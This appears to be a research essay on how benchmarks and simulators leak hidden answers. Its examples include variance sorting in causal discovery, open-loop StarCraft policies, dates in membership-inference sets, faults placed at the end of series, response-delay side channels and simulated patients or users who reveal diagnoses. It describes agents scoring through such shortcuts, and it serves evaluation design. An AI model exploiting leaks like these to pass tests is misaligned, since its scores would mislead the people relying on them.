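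They also built *sortnregress*, a baseline that exploits the pattern. It sorts the variables by increasing variance, then regresses each variable on all those before it using the lasso, a method that sets weak coefficients to zero. It draws an arrow for each coefficient that remains. No step tests which of two variables is the cause.

On standard benchmarks, the baseline performed about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two of the best-known methods of the time, which find the graph by continuous optimization and had produced surprisingly good results. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald copied common simulation settings, with 10 to 50 variables, 1,000 observations, and weights of either sign between 0.5 and 2 in size. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94. This is partly because two thirds of such weights are larger than 1 in size, and an arrow with a weight that large normally makes the effect vary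 more than the cause even before the effect's own noise is added.

NOTEARS minimizes squared prediction error, so it could pick up the pattern without anyone intending it. With only two variables, A and B, the model A → B has the smaller total error exactly when A has the smaller variance. The method therefore points the arrow toward the variable with the larger variance, regardless of the true causal direction.

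Standardizing the data reduced the baseline to the level of a random ordering and made NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM perform far worse. Another version of GOLEM, which allows the noise to differ between variables, improved. On a real dataset of protein signals in cells, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and the methods did not show the consistent ranking seen in the simulations. Sorting by variance also helped in one nonlinear benchmark, where *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* reports an average of 7.7 wrongly predicted effects of interventions, compared with 27.9 after sorting at random.

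Ng and colleagues dispute that varsortability explains why NOTEARS does worse on standardized data. In a 2024 reply, summarized in *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024), they point out that NOTEARS can fail even when varsortability is high. They add that the method assumes equal noise in every variable, which standardizing breaks, so nobody should have expected it to work afterward. This is a fair defense of the algorithm, but it does little to defend the benchmark, because equal noise on a known scale is itself information about the direction of the arrows, and a user whose columns are in meters, dollars and degrees doesn't have it.

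### A pattern that survives rescaling

The small calculation with correlations suggests that some sorting rule should work on standardized data too. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found one in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. They sort variables by R², the share of each variable's variance that a regression on all the others can explain. Changing a column's units does not change R².

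The reasoning starts from the share of a variable's variance that comes from its causes. In the chain, this share is 0 for X1, 1/2 for X2 and 2/3 for X3. In a longer chain, the hundredth variable's share would be 99%, and its own noise would hardly matter. Computing this share requires knowing the causes, so R² is used instead. R² is an imperfect substitute because effects also help to predict their causes. The R² values in the chain are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, with the middle variable highest because it has a neighbor on each side. R²-sortability, defined in the same way as varsortability, is therefore 2/3 here rather than 1.

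In larger random graphs, R²-sortability is often much closer to 1. Reisach, Tami and colleagues proved that R² approaches 1 as chains get longer whenever the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero. For weights spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, that average is about 0.16. They also simulated 1,000 graphs with 20 variables each and standardized the data. Where R²-sortability was close to 1, sorting the variables by R² and then regressing outperformed PC, a classic method based on independence tests, and matched or outperformed FGES, which searches for the best-scoring graph.

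The protein data show that a pattern can be present in real data and still be of little use. Their R²-sortability was 0.82, well above chance, but sorting by R² gave an average of 48.1 errors about the effects of interventions, compared with 52.6 for a random order, 43.7 for PC and 53 for a graph with no arrows.

### Generators designed to remove the order

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proposes a generator called the iSCM, which rescales each variable to variance 1 before using it to compute the next, rather than standardizing all the data at the end. In the three-variable chain, X2 then has the same variance as X1 when it is used to compute X3, and both neighboring correlations are 0.71. The reversed chain and the graph with X2 as common cause give the same two correlations, which removes the leak in this example. Ormaniec and colleagues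 prove more generally that, for linear models whose graphs contain no cycles even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, knowing the range of the weights doesn't help to choose between equivalent graphs.

The pattern is harder to remove in denser graphs. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) compared several of these generators and found that some reverse it. In dense graphs from the iSCM, R² tends to fall along the causal order. A method by Squires and colleagues, which makes noise account for exactly half of each variable's variance, produces a reversed pattern as strong as the original. A reversed pattern is no improvement, because an agent can sort variables by decreasing R² as easily as by increasing R². Herman and colleagues propose another way to draw weights and noise, called UUMC, which limits neither how strong nor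 how weak an effect can be. They also argue that R² should fall mildly along the causal order in realistic data, in which case a generator with no pattern would be slightly wrong.

All of these generators change the numbers on the arrows but not how the graph is drawn. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* that the graph can reveal the order too. They define a variable's relatives as the variable itself, its ancestors, and all of their descendants. An effect has all the relatives of its cause and may gain more through its other causes, so the number of relatives never falls from cause to effect. In the plain chain, all three variables have three relatives, so counting them does not reveal the order. If a fourth variable also causes X3, then X3 has four relatives while X1 and X2 still have three, so X3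 must come after both.

One can estimate the count from data as the number of other columns that each column is noticeably correlated with. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues found that sorting by this count works well for random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, which covers many published benchmarks. It also works on data from the iSCM and UUMC. Scores on real graphs vary widely. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the protein network scores 0.50, which is chance level, and a model of a complete production line scores 0.96.

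Unlike the earlier patterns, this last one does not meet the definition of a leak if E is the pattern of independence. Which variables are correlated is part of that pattern, so the number of relatives adds nothing to it and I(Z; C | E) is zero. The random graphs instead make E unusually informative. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, no other graph has the same independences, so a perfect solver could recover every arrow from E alone. Its score would be genuine but would be weak evidence of performance on graphs of other shapes, such as long chains.

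*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares FLOP with DirectLiNGAM on data with non-Gaussian noise, and finds that the better method depends on the graph. FLOP looks only for the equivalence class and has to pick the remaining directions at random, while DirectLiNGAM can in principle find every direction from such data. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better because the equivalence classes were small and left few directions to guess. On chains of 50 variables, DirectLiNGAM did better because FLOP found the right connections but had to guess which of 50 equivalent graphs was the true one.

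### Time series and current practice

In time series, a variable can depend on the past as well as the present. Lohse and Wahl adapted both sorting measures to this case and found that the pattern is weaker overall. In their simulations, varsortability was about 0.7 for effects within the same time step, but only 0.54 to 0.58 when they included delayed effects. The simulated climate datasets from a 2019 competition had values around 0.9. The winning team had exploited a related pattern in these data, where large regression coefficients tended to mark true causal links.

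Some benchmark designers now measure the pattern. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for generating time-series tests, reports a varsortability of 0.93 for effects within the same time step in its raw data. Sorting by variance and regressing reached an F1 score of 0.93, close to the 0.99 of DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS. The F1 score combines missed and false arrows, and its best value is 1. The effect of scale was more than 0.05 in six of nine variants of the data. It was exactly zero for methods that ignore scale, so the leak changes the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

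Other studies run the sorting baselines alongside the methods they compare. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), sorting by variance made an average of 5.4 errors in the arrows of ten-variable graphs, while PC, GES (another search for the best-scoring graph) and DirectLiNGAM made between 27 and 29. When the variables were rescaled, sorting by variance made 23.6 errors and sorting by R² made 8.8. Without the baselines, a reader might think a method that made 10 errors on the original data was a great advance.

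The practice isn't universal, and Kugler and colleagues doubt that better generators can solve the problem completely. In the iSCM, for example, rescaling confines the effective weights to a smaller range, where real dependencies are more often so weak that they look like independence. That puts methods based on independence at a disadvantage. They conjecture that any way of drawing random models will favor some methods over others, so designers can shift such patterns but never eliminate them all. They don't prove this, but it fits well with the history of patterns found first in variance, then in R², then in relatives.

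### When the pattern is real

The objection to these repairs is that real causes and effects may also differ in scale. If they do, a benchmark without the pattern is unrealistic, and using the pattern is scientifically legitimate. Kugler and colleagues ask why researchers treat varsortability as a defect to remove while accepting other untestable assumptions, such as noise of equal size in every variable.

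The best evidence for the objection comes from two kinds of physical data that Lohse and Wahl examined. The first comes from the Causal Chamber, a set of laboratory devices in which experimenters control lights, fans and sensors, so the causes are known. Varsortability was above 0.9 in almost every dataset. The second is extreme water flow at river measuring stations, where upstream stations count as causes of downstream ones. The pattern was reversed there, with a varsortability of 0.07 for the Danube and 0.29 to 0.43 for three stretches of the Colorado.

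Lohse and Wahl hypothesize physical explanations. In the chamber, the variables people control come first, and turbulence and other noise build up further along. A river widens toward its mouth, which dampens extreme flows.

These results show that scale can carry real causal information, but that we can't know in advance whether causes or effects will vary more. Sorting by rising variance works well on simulated data, but on the Danube it gave an F1 score of 0.08, slightly worse than the 0.11 from a random order. Reversing the rule raised the score to 0.20, still below the 0.56 reached by PCMCI+, a method based on independence tests. An agent that had learned from standard simulations that effects vary more than their causes would have gotten the direction of causation on the river backward.

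A designer who wants to keep such a pattern in a test therefore has to show, by measurements or a physical argument, that the simulated system really has it, and then count scale as part of E. The designer can't let the pattern in through a default range of weights and then credit the agent with working out the causes from the dependencies. Lohse and Wahl accept sorting by variance where there is a physical reason for it, but they note that such a reason may leave nothing to discover. For example, someone who knows enough about a river to predict that extreme flows shrink downstream already knows which way it runs.

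## Timing: step counts, dates and delays

Every event in a simulation happens at some time, so a generator with neutral names and shuffled lists can still reveal Z through its timing. Four channels can carry this information:

| Channel | What the agent sees | How it can come to depend on Z |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | A counter, or its own count of turns | A pump always becomes worn at step 50 |
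| Dates | Timestamps and years in records | The program copies old service records for healthy pumps and stamps the worn pump's record with today's date |
| Delay | The time between a request and the answer | The program does an extra calculation for the worn pump |
| Length | The number of steps in a log, or of words in a reply | Each pump's log stops when that pump fails, so the worn pump has the shortest one |

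Time-based identifiers such as UUIDv7 encode dates. A camera frame captured one step late can show the agent something it was not supposed to see.

### Open-loop policies in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, became perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperating agents. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, sees only what is near that unit, and must help defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. Each of the 14 maps starts with the same units in the same places every time, yet researchers treated SMAC as a test of acting on partial information.

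If neither the start nor the rules of a game involve chance, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and an agent can play it without observing anything. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how far this would work in SMAC. Using two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, they trained open-loop policies, which received only the agent's ID and the time step, and closed-loop policies, which also received the usual observations. As is normal with these algorithms, both kinds of policy could use the full state of the battle during training but not during play.

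Open-loop policies trained with MAPPO did as well as closed-loop ones on several maps, including 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they were clearly worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop QMIX policies on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. These did well on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. There were only four maps where neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

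However, according to an appendix, the open-loop agents still had SMAC's list of currently allowed actions. SMAC allows an attack only when the enemy is in range, so the list revealed to each agent which enemies were close. Some of the open-loop wins may have depended on this information, but the experiment can't show how many.

Ellis and colleagues also examined what QMIX had learned from normal observations. QMIX estimates the team's future reward from the state of the battle and the agents' actions. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce these estimates with chosen features blanked out. With only the time step left, the typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and about 15% at its peak, which was not much worse than with every feature visible. This result is weaker evidence than the win rates, because future reward may depend mostly on how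 far the battle has gone, and an error of 5% could still hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

### Meaningful partial observability and later benchmarks

SMAC hides some information from its agents, but that information rarely matters. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's present or future actions that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. In SMAC, units see farther than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so an agent can usually find out what it needs by moving forward.

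SMACv2, the replacement for SMAC, draws the units and starting positions at random for each battle. It also gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range for close-combat units. The open-loop policy didn't learn to play well on any of the new maps, which also suggests that the list of allowed actions isn't enough to win when battles vary. In the regression, blanking every feature raised the error by at least 12% of the average estimate on the SMACv2 maps, compared with at most 7% on the SMAC maps.

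Random starts alone don't make agents depend on each other's information, so Ellis and colleagues added a harder variant. In its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see that enemy. The researchers also removed the list of allowed actions, because hiding enemies made little difference when the list was available. Without it, both algorithms did far worse when enemies were hidden than when all agents could see them.

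*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, another modified version of SMAC. It adds noise to the observations and variety to the starting states.

A more recent audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), compared agents trained with and without memory on 37 scenarios from several cooperative benchmarks. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 16 of them (43%). The other 21 don't necessarily leak, because an agent without memory still sees its current surroundings, which may legitimately be enough. In Hanabi, a card game used as a standard test of hidden information, the training algorithms failed to make good use of memory.

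The audit also measured whether one agent's private information helps to predict another agent's actions, which is close to meaningful partial observability. Such information helped in 6 of 9 maps from the original SMAC and in 2 of 3 in the style of SMACv2. Three maps are too few to show that the redesign had no effect, but Tessera and colleagues reasonably doubt that it widened the gap as intended. A redesign of the cooking game Overcooked that deliberately hid information from teammates raised the share from 1 of 5 kitchen layouts to 9 of 11.

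### Rule changes on a fixed schedule

Tests of adaptation have a similar weakness if a hidden rule always changes at the same step. A recent example is the benchmark in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which studies language agents whose stored memories go out of date. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40: a stable phase, a light drift, a full reversal and a return. The tool that worked before the reversal stops working, and the agent has to discover this from its results.

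Zhou and colleagues withhold the phase labels and future boundaries from every method except one diagnostic baseline. But task 81 is always the first one after the reversal, so an agent that has seen the schedule before can infer both by counting tasks. Nothing suggests that this affected the results. The best memory system succeeded on 95% of the tasks in the reversal phase, and its errors came mainly just after the change, before it had seen enough contrary evidence. An agent that exploited the schedule could have avoided those errors. The risk would be greater if someone trained a model on many such runs or showed it solved runs.

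Drawing the time of a single change at random reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. If the change is equally likely at each of 160 steps, it has happened by step 150 in 94% of runs, so an agent could assume the new rule late in the run. With two possible rules, a designer can remove the leak by starting under either rule with equal probability and then switching with the same small probability at every step. Both rules are then equally likely at every step. If the designer wants late changes to be more likely, the step number belongs in E, and the ideal observer should use it too.

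### Dates in tests of membership inference

The best measurements of date leakage come from membership inference, where the hidden variable is whether a model's training data included a given text. People use it to look for copyrighted books or test questions in training data. The evidence is supposed to come from the model's behavior, such as the probability it assigns to the text.

To test a method, researchers need "members", texts from the training data, and "non-members", similar texts from outside it. Companies rarely publish a suitable set of non-members, so many researchers used old texts as members and texts newer than the model as non-members. Anything that reveals a text's age then reveals Z.

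Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built predictors that never query a model. Some look for dates, others count words or search for telltale phrases. On all eight evaluation sets they tried, these blind baselines beat the best published method that did have access to a model:

| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published method | Blind baseline |
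|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
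| Project Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. Some of the margins are tiny, but that doesn't matter much because a blind baseline should score at chance. When it reaches 79.9%, a score of 79.6% is no evidence that the other method got any information from the model.

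WikiMIA contains Wikipedia pages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onward. Labeling a text a member if the latest date it mentions falls before 2023 identified 52.3% of members with a 5% false-alarm rate. Counting words raised this to 94.7%. In the first arXiv set, Das and colleagues found that papers citing nothing from 2022 or later were always members.

The Gutenberg set shows how hard it is to remove date information afterward. Both groups contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were added to the online library later, and at some point the library had changed the format of the preface it adds to each book, for example by changing a link's ending from ".htm" to ".html". A baseline that searched the first 1,000 characters for such traces found 55.1% of members. It still found 16.6% when given only the text of the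 books. A generator can easily have the same problem if its author updates a template halfway through a project.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, texts used before and after a copy was saved come from the same distribution, but only the earlier ones are members of that copy's training data. On this split, the blind baselines had an AUC of 49.0% to 50.5%. The published methods did no better, at 48.7% to 51.3%, on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

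*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses members chosen to match the non-members in wording and, where known, in date and quality. Its blind baseline averaged 50%, and the best methods reached 68%. These results are compatible with the near-failure in *CheckMIABench*, because the simplest of the best methods averaged only 59% on data from the main stage of training. Much of the higher overall score came from curated math problems, which were far easier to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUC of some methods by up to 42 points.

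*FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image sets it tested. LAION-MI was mostly unaffected in that test, although Das and colleagues had identified some of its members from their captions. The results probably differ because the *FiMMIA* baseline used features of the images, and a blind baseline can detect differences only in the features it examines.

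### Faults near the end of a series

In anomaly detection, a program searches a series of measurements, such as a pump's pressure over a month, for the moment when something went wrong. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that in popular datasets from Yahoo and NASA, many of the faults came near the end of the series. They call this run-to-failure bias, because machines often run until they break and the recording ends there. A method that always marks the last point as the fault therefore has an excellent chance of being right without reading any measurements.

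A simulator has this bias if its main loop ends when the fault occurs. Adding a fixed number of steps after the fault doesn't help, because an agent can count back from the end. The designer should choose the length of the series first, then choose the time of the fault independently.

For some series in their replacement archive, Wu and Keogh took a recording without faults and inserted one at a random place. In one, they replaced a single step of a person's right foot with a step of the weaker left foot, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it by careful inspection. But the archive's file names include the fault's location. For example, one series whose name ends in 5400_5600 has its fault between points 5,400 and 5,600.

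Some of the bias may be worth keeping. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), a survey, points out that systems are more likely to run normally and then fail than the other way around, and a monitoring program could fairly use that. But a real monitoring program has no data showing which measurement will be the last, whereas an agent with the complete file does. Showing the series one point at a time, with no indication of its length, would keep the realistic part of the bias without revealing where the series ends.

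Later work has moved away from the old datasets. *PaAno* (2026), for example, uses the newer TSB-AD benchmark, partly to avoid series in which faults occur only at the end. It also objects to series with only one fault, which Wu and Keogh recommend. One fault per series makes scoring simple, but it also reveals to the agent that there is exactly one to find, so the designer has to count that information as part of E.

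### Response delays

Suppose the agent in the pump test can request a pump's alarm reading as often as it likes. The reading stays the same within an episode, so repeated requests add nothing to E. But each request about the worn pump makes the program update a model of the wear, which adds 2 ms to the delay on average. Delays have a standard deviation of 4 ms, so one slow answer is only weak evidence that a pump is worn.

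After 16 readings per pump, each pump's average delay has a standard error of 4/√16, or 1 ms, so the 2 ms gap is two standard errors. If the delays are independent and normally distributed, an agent that ignores the alarms and names the pump with the longest average delay is right in 71% of episodes. The same strategy would score 24% with one reading per pump and 99% with 64. An agent that doesn't use the delays can still score at most 42.1%. Optimally combining the alarms with 16 delays per pump gives about 82%.

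These figures are calculated, not measured. A language model has no clock of its own, so a delay can help it only if something turns the delay into text, such as a log with millisecond timestamps or a shell where the agent can time its own requests. A robot controller or a person may notice delays directly.

A difference in delay is a leak only if it gives the agent information about the hidden state that the reading doesn't. Suppose reporting an alarm takes 2 ms longer than reporting silence, whichever pump it comes from. Worn pumps sound their alarms more often, so their readings take 1.2 ms longer on average than those of healthy pumps. The agent already knows which alarms sounded, so this delay gives it no further information. To check for a leak, a designer therefore has to compare the delays of worn and healthy pumps that gave the same reading.

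### Constant-time tests from cryptography

Cryptographers have long studied delays, because an attacker who can time a program may be able to work out its secret key. Their defense is constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced dudect, a small tool that tests code for this property without a model of the hardware.

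Trail of Bits, a security company, describes the usual procedure. The tester prepares two classes of input, one that always has the same value and one that contains random values. For each run, the tool picks a class at random, so that slow changes in the machine affect both equally, and measures how long the code takes. It then applies Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average times by its standard error:

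t = (mean A − mean B) / √(s²A/nA + s²B/nB)

Here s² is the variance of the times in a class and n is the number of measurements. A large t, positive or negative, means the running time depends on the input.

The procedure comes from test vector leakage assessment, a method for checking whether a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions reveal its secrets. The cryptography research group CRoCS explains that dudect replaces those physical measurements with running times. Dudect can also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. That matters if, for example, the worn pump's answers are sometimes very fast and sometimes very slow but take the same time on average.

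A standard example of code that fails is `memcmp`, which programmers use to compare two pieces of data such as passwords. It can stop at the first difference, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes longer to reject. In the tool's documentation, Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede report a t of 1,271 for it after about 370,000 measurements. Reparaz also compared two versions of the AES cipher. The version that looks up values in a table leaked timing information, while a version that computes them with logical operations did not. A simulator that caches some results could leak in much the same way as the table version, because a stored result comes back faster than a new one.

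For the pump test, the two classes are requests about worn pumps and about healthy pumps with the same alarm reading. The designer can pool many episodes, which gives a large advantage over the agent. If we ignore the split by reading for simplicity, 100 episodes with 16 readings per pump give 1,600 delays from worn pumps and 11,200 from healthy ones. The standard error of the difference is then 0.11 ms, so the 2 ms gap gives a t of about 19.

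A small t doesn't prove that the code is constant-time, since the leak may appear only with other inputs, on another machine or after more measurements. *DALC-CT* (2026) lists two alternatives to timing tests: tools that watch the program's instructions as it runs, and formal methods that try to prove the code is constant-time. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) applies TIMECOP, a tool of the first kind, to proposed digital signature schemes. TIMECOP marks the secret key as uninitialized memory, so that an ordinary memory checker can report places where the timing may depend on the key. It can raise false alarms and can miss leaks in code that a particular run doesn't reach. A simulator's author could mark Z in the same way.

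The simplest fix is to compute all readings before the episode begins and return each one after the same fixed delay, which must be longer than the slowest lookup. Timestamps in the log should come from the simulated clock. Adding random delays is a poor substitute. When their standard deviation is raised from 4 ms to 8 ms, the agent still reaches 71% but needs 64 readings per pump instead of 16.

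## Generated text: simulators and case files that know the answer

Identifiers, list positions and timestamps are separate from the evidence, so a designer can usually remove them without changing it. Removing leaks is much harder when a language model writes the evidence. In many current tests, a model plays the patient, the customer or the laboratory, with Z in its prompt so that its answers fit the case. The text the agent reads at the start often comes from someone who also knew Z, such as the doctor who wrote the discharge summary.

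Simulated tests of medical diagnosis are the clearest examples. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) gives the simulated patient the complete case record, which the tested system doesn't have. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, DiagGym, to generate the results of any examination the diagnostic agent orders. DiagGym's input includes the final diagnosis, which the agent's opening text omits.

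Generated results have to depend on Z to some extent, since a patient with kidney failure should have abnormal kidney values. The leak is whatever the text reveals beyond what a real test would. Suppose a language model writes up the eight alarm readings in the pump test, with the worn bay in its prompt, and tidies them to make a more coherent story. It turns half of the worn pump's silences into alarms and half of the healthy pumps' false alarms into silence. The worn pump's alarm now sounds with probability 0.9 and each healthy pump's with probability 0.1, so the best possible accuracy is

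0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁸)/(8 × 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9⁷/8 = 0.647

The ceiling has risen from 42.1% to 64.7%, even though the worn pump is never named. An agent gets the benefit just by reading the alarms as the designer intended.

A simulator can also leak information by declining to answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published medical cases into interactive tests. A "gatekeeper" model holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals findings only on request. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published case didn't mention a test, which hinted to the agent that it was on the wrong track. The gatekeeper now invents a plausible result without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. That is good evidence against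 blatant hints, but a reviewer who reads replies one at a time would not notice if the findings fit the diagnosis too neatly.

### Simulated users who say too much

The crudest leak occurs when a simulated user states the answer. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, examined iEvaLM, a test of systems that recommend films in conversation. A language model plays the user and has the title of a target film in its prompt. The system has five turns to recommend that film. The simulated user sometimes named the film. In other cases, the title already appeared in the human-written conversation that opens the test.

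Excluding successes that followed either kind of leak reduced ChatGPT's rate of naming the target first from 22.0% to 4.4% on one dataset. It also reversed the ranking of KBRD, an older recommender, and its rival BARCOR. KBRD had the target among its top ten more often than BARCOR before the correction (22.9% against 19.0%), but less often after it (14.3% against 18.7%). The corrected scores are probably too low, because some of the excluded conversations would have succeeded without the leak.

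Zhu, Huang and Sang then built a simulated user that has only the target film's attributes until the system recommends the film. This removed most of the leaks in the user's replies, but not all. A simulated user who mentions liking a certain director may go on to list the director's best films, including the target, because the model can work out what the prompt leaves out. Two years later, *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leakage among three critical problems with such users.

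Simulated users also give the agent information it is allowed to have, but too early. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven language models play the customer in 375 customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The customer's instructions were to wait until the agent asked for information, but one customer opened with a name and phone number.

Early disclosure was the most common violation, and 24.4% of the agent's successful episodes contained some violation. It changed the success rate by only 4 points on average, in no consistent direction. But in successful episodes with such customers, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls. (A language model judged the violations, and one author checked a small sample.) This counts as a leak if the purpose of the test is to measure whether the agent can find out what it needs, and it barely shows in the success rate.

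Real customers are less forthcoming than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on a related benchmark and finds that the simulators tend to give complete information at the start. Some designers now try to prevent this. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), for example, describes simulated psychiatric patients whose disclosures are meant to depend on what the interviewer asks.

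### HindAudit and its three channels

The most thorough measurement of such leaks is HindAudit, which Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, carried out on hospital records. It separates three channels through which the diagnosis can reach an agent:

- the line in the simulator's prompt that states the diagnosis
- the rest of the patient's record in that prompt, which somebody wrote after the diagnosis
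- the case text that the agent itself reads

The data are 27,489 emergency admissions in 50 common diagnosis groups, taken from MIMIC-IV, a database from one US medical center. For 460 of these patients, simulators generated laboratory results from prompts that contained the history and the diagnosis, the history alone, or only the patient's sex and chief complaint (the main reason for coming to hospital). Some simulators were prompted gatekeepers, which are general language models given instructions. Others, including DiagGym, had been trained on real records.

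Zhu, Li and Mao measured leakage with judges, which are classifiers trained only on real records to predict the diagnosis from laboratory results. If a judge does better on simulated results than on real ones, the simulated results point to the diagnosis more clearly than real results would. But a judge trained this way can't learn a cue that never occurs in real records, such as an extra decimal place that a simulator adds for one disease.

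Before each run, they wrote down the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for deciding the outcome. "Probability" below means the average probability a classifier assigned to the true diagnosis, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Registered comparison | Difference in points | Rule met? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained simulator with the diagnosis, against real results | Accuracy −8.0 (−11.3 to −4.6) | No |
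| Gatekeeper with the diagnosis line, against the same one without it | Accuracy +0.7 (−0.4 to +1.7) | No |
| Gatekeeper with the full record, against real results | Probability −14.3 (−17.2 to −11.4) | No |
| The same gatekeeper, against one with only sex and complaint | Probability +1.7 (+0.7 to +2.7) | No, because the rule also required beating real results |
| Benchmark summary, against chief complaint | Probability +0.2 (−0.8 to +1.3) | No |
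| Agent with a full-record gatekeeper, against one with only sex and complaint | Accuracy 0.0 (−1.5 to +1.5) | No |
| Larger gatekeeper with the full record, against real results | Probability −11.7 (−14.6 to −8.9) | No |
| Two kinds of benchmark text, against a reconstruction of what was known on arrival | Accuracy +11.1 (+8.9 to +13.2) and +18.1 (+15.8 to +20.3) | Yes |

Six registered tests failed in a row before the last one succeeded (the third and fourth rows belong to one test). The team designed each new test after seeing the previous result.

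### What the failed tests show about simulators

Telling the simulator the diagnosis had almost no effect on the laboratory results, the channel that benchmark builders guard most carefully. Across five simulators, it raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

The prompted gatekeepers had the opposite problem from the tidied alarms, because their results said too little about the disease. Zhu, Li and Mao measured how much of the real signal survived:

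retention = (p_sim − 1/50) / (p_real − 1/50)

Here p_sim and p_real are the average probabilities that a judge assigns to the true diagnosis from simulated and real results, and 1/50 is chance. When simulators wrote results from the prompt alone, the gatekeepers retained 16% to 32% of the signal and DiagGym retained 72%. With a more flexible judge, the figure for the gatekeepers rose to 43% to 62%, still below DiagGym. The choice of simulator therefore mattered much more than whether its prompt contained the diagnosis.

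These results don't rule out leakage from simulators. The agent in the registered test scored 20.7% with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none. It barely used the results, so the test was weak. A later exploratory analysis tested a larger agent on 175 patients whose conditions laboratory tests usually establish. Its top five diagnoses included the right one 8.0 percentage points more often with a full-record gatekeeper than with real results, even though the judge found less signal in the simulated results.

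The likely explanation is that the gatekeeper makes results more typical of the disease when it has the full record. Patients sometimes have a normal result where their disease usually produces an abnormal one. The gatekeeper changed 61% of these results to the typical abnormal ones when it had the full record, compared with 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. These changes may supply the few decisive values an agent looks for, while the other values become less informative. Zhu, Li and Mao offer this only as a hypothesis, and they did not correct the analysis for multiple comparisons. They also did not test proprietary models or free-text reports, such as descriptions of scans, which leave more room for hints.

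### Case text written after the diagnosis

The text the agent reads made a much larger difference. Four language models read different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and chose among the 50 groups of diagnoses:

| Description | Accuracy | Accuracy with diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
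| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The reconstruction combines the emergency department's first record, including vital signs and pain, with the patient's earlier medical history. A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries, following DiagGym's instruction to describe only the time before arrival. The summaries also had to pass DiagGym's filter, which rejects any that directly state the diagnosis.

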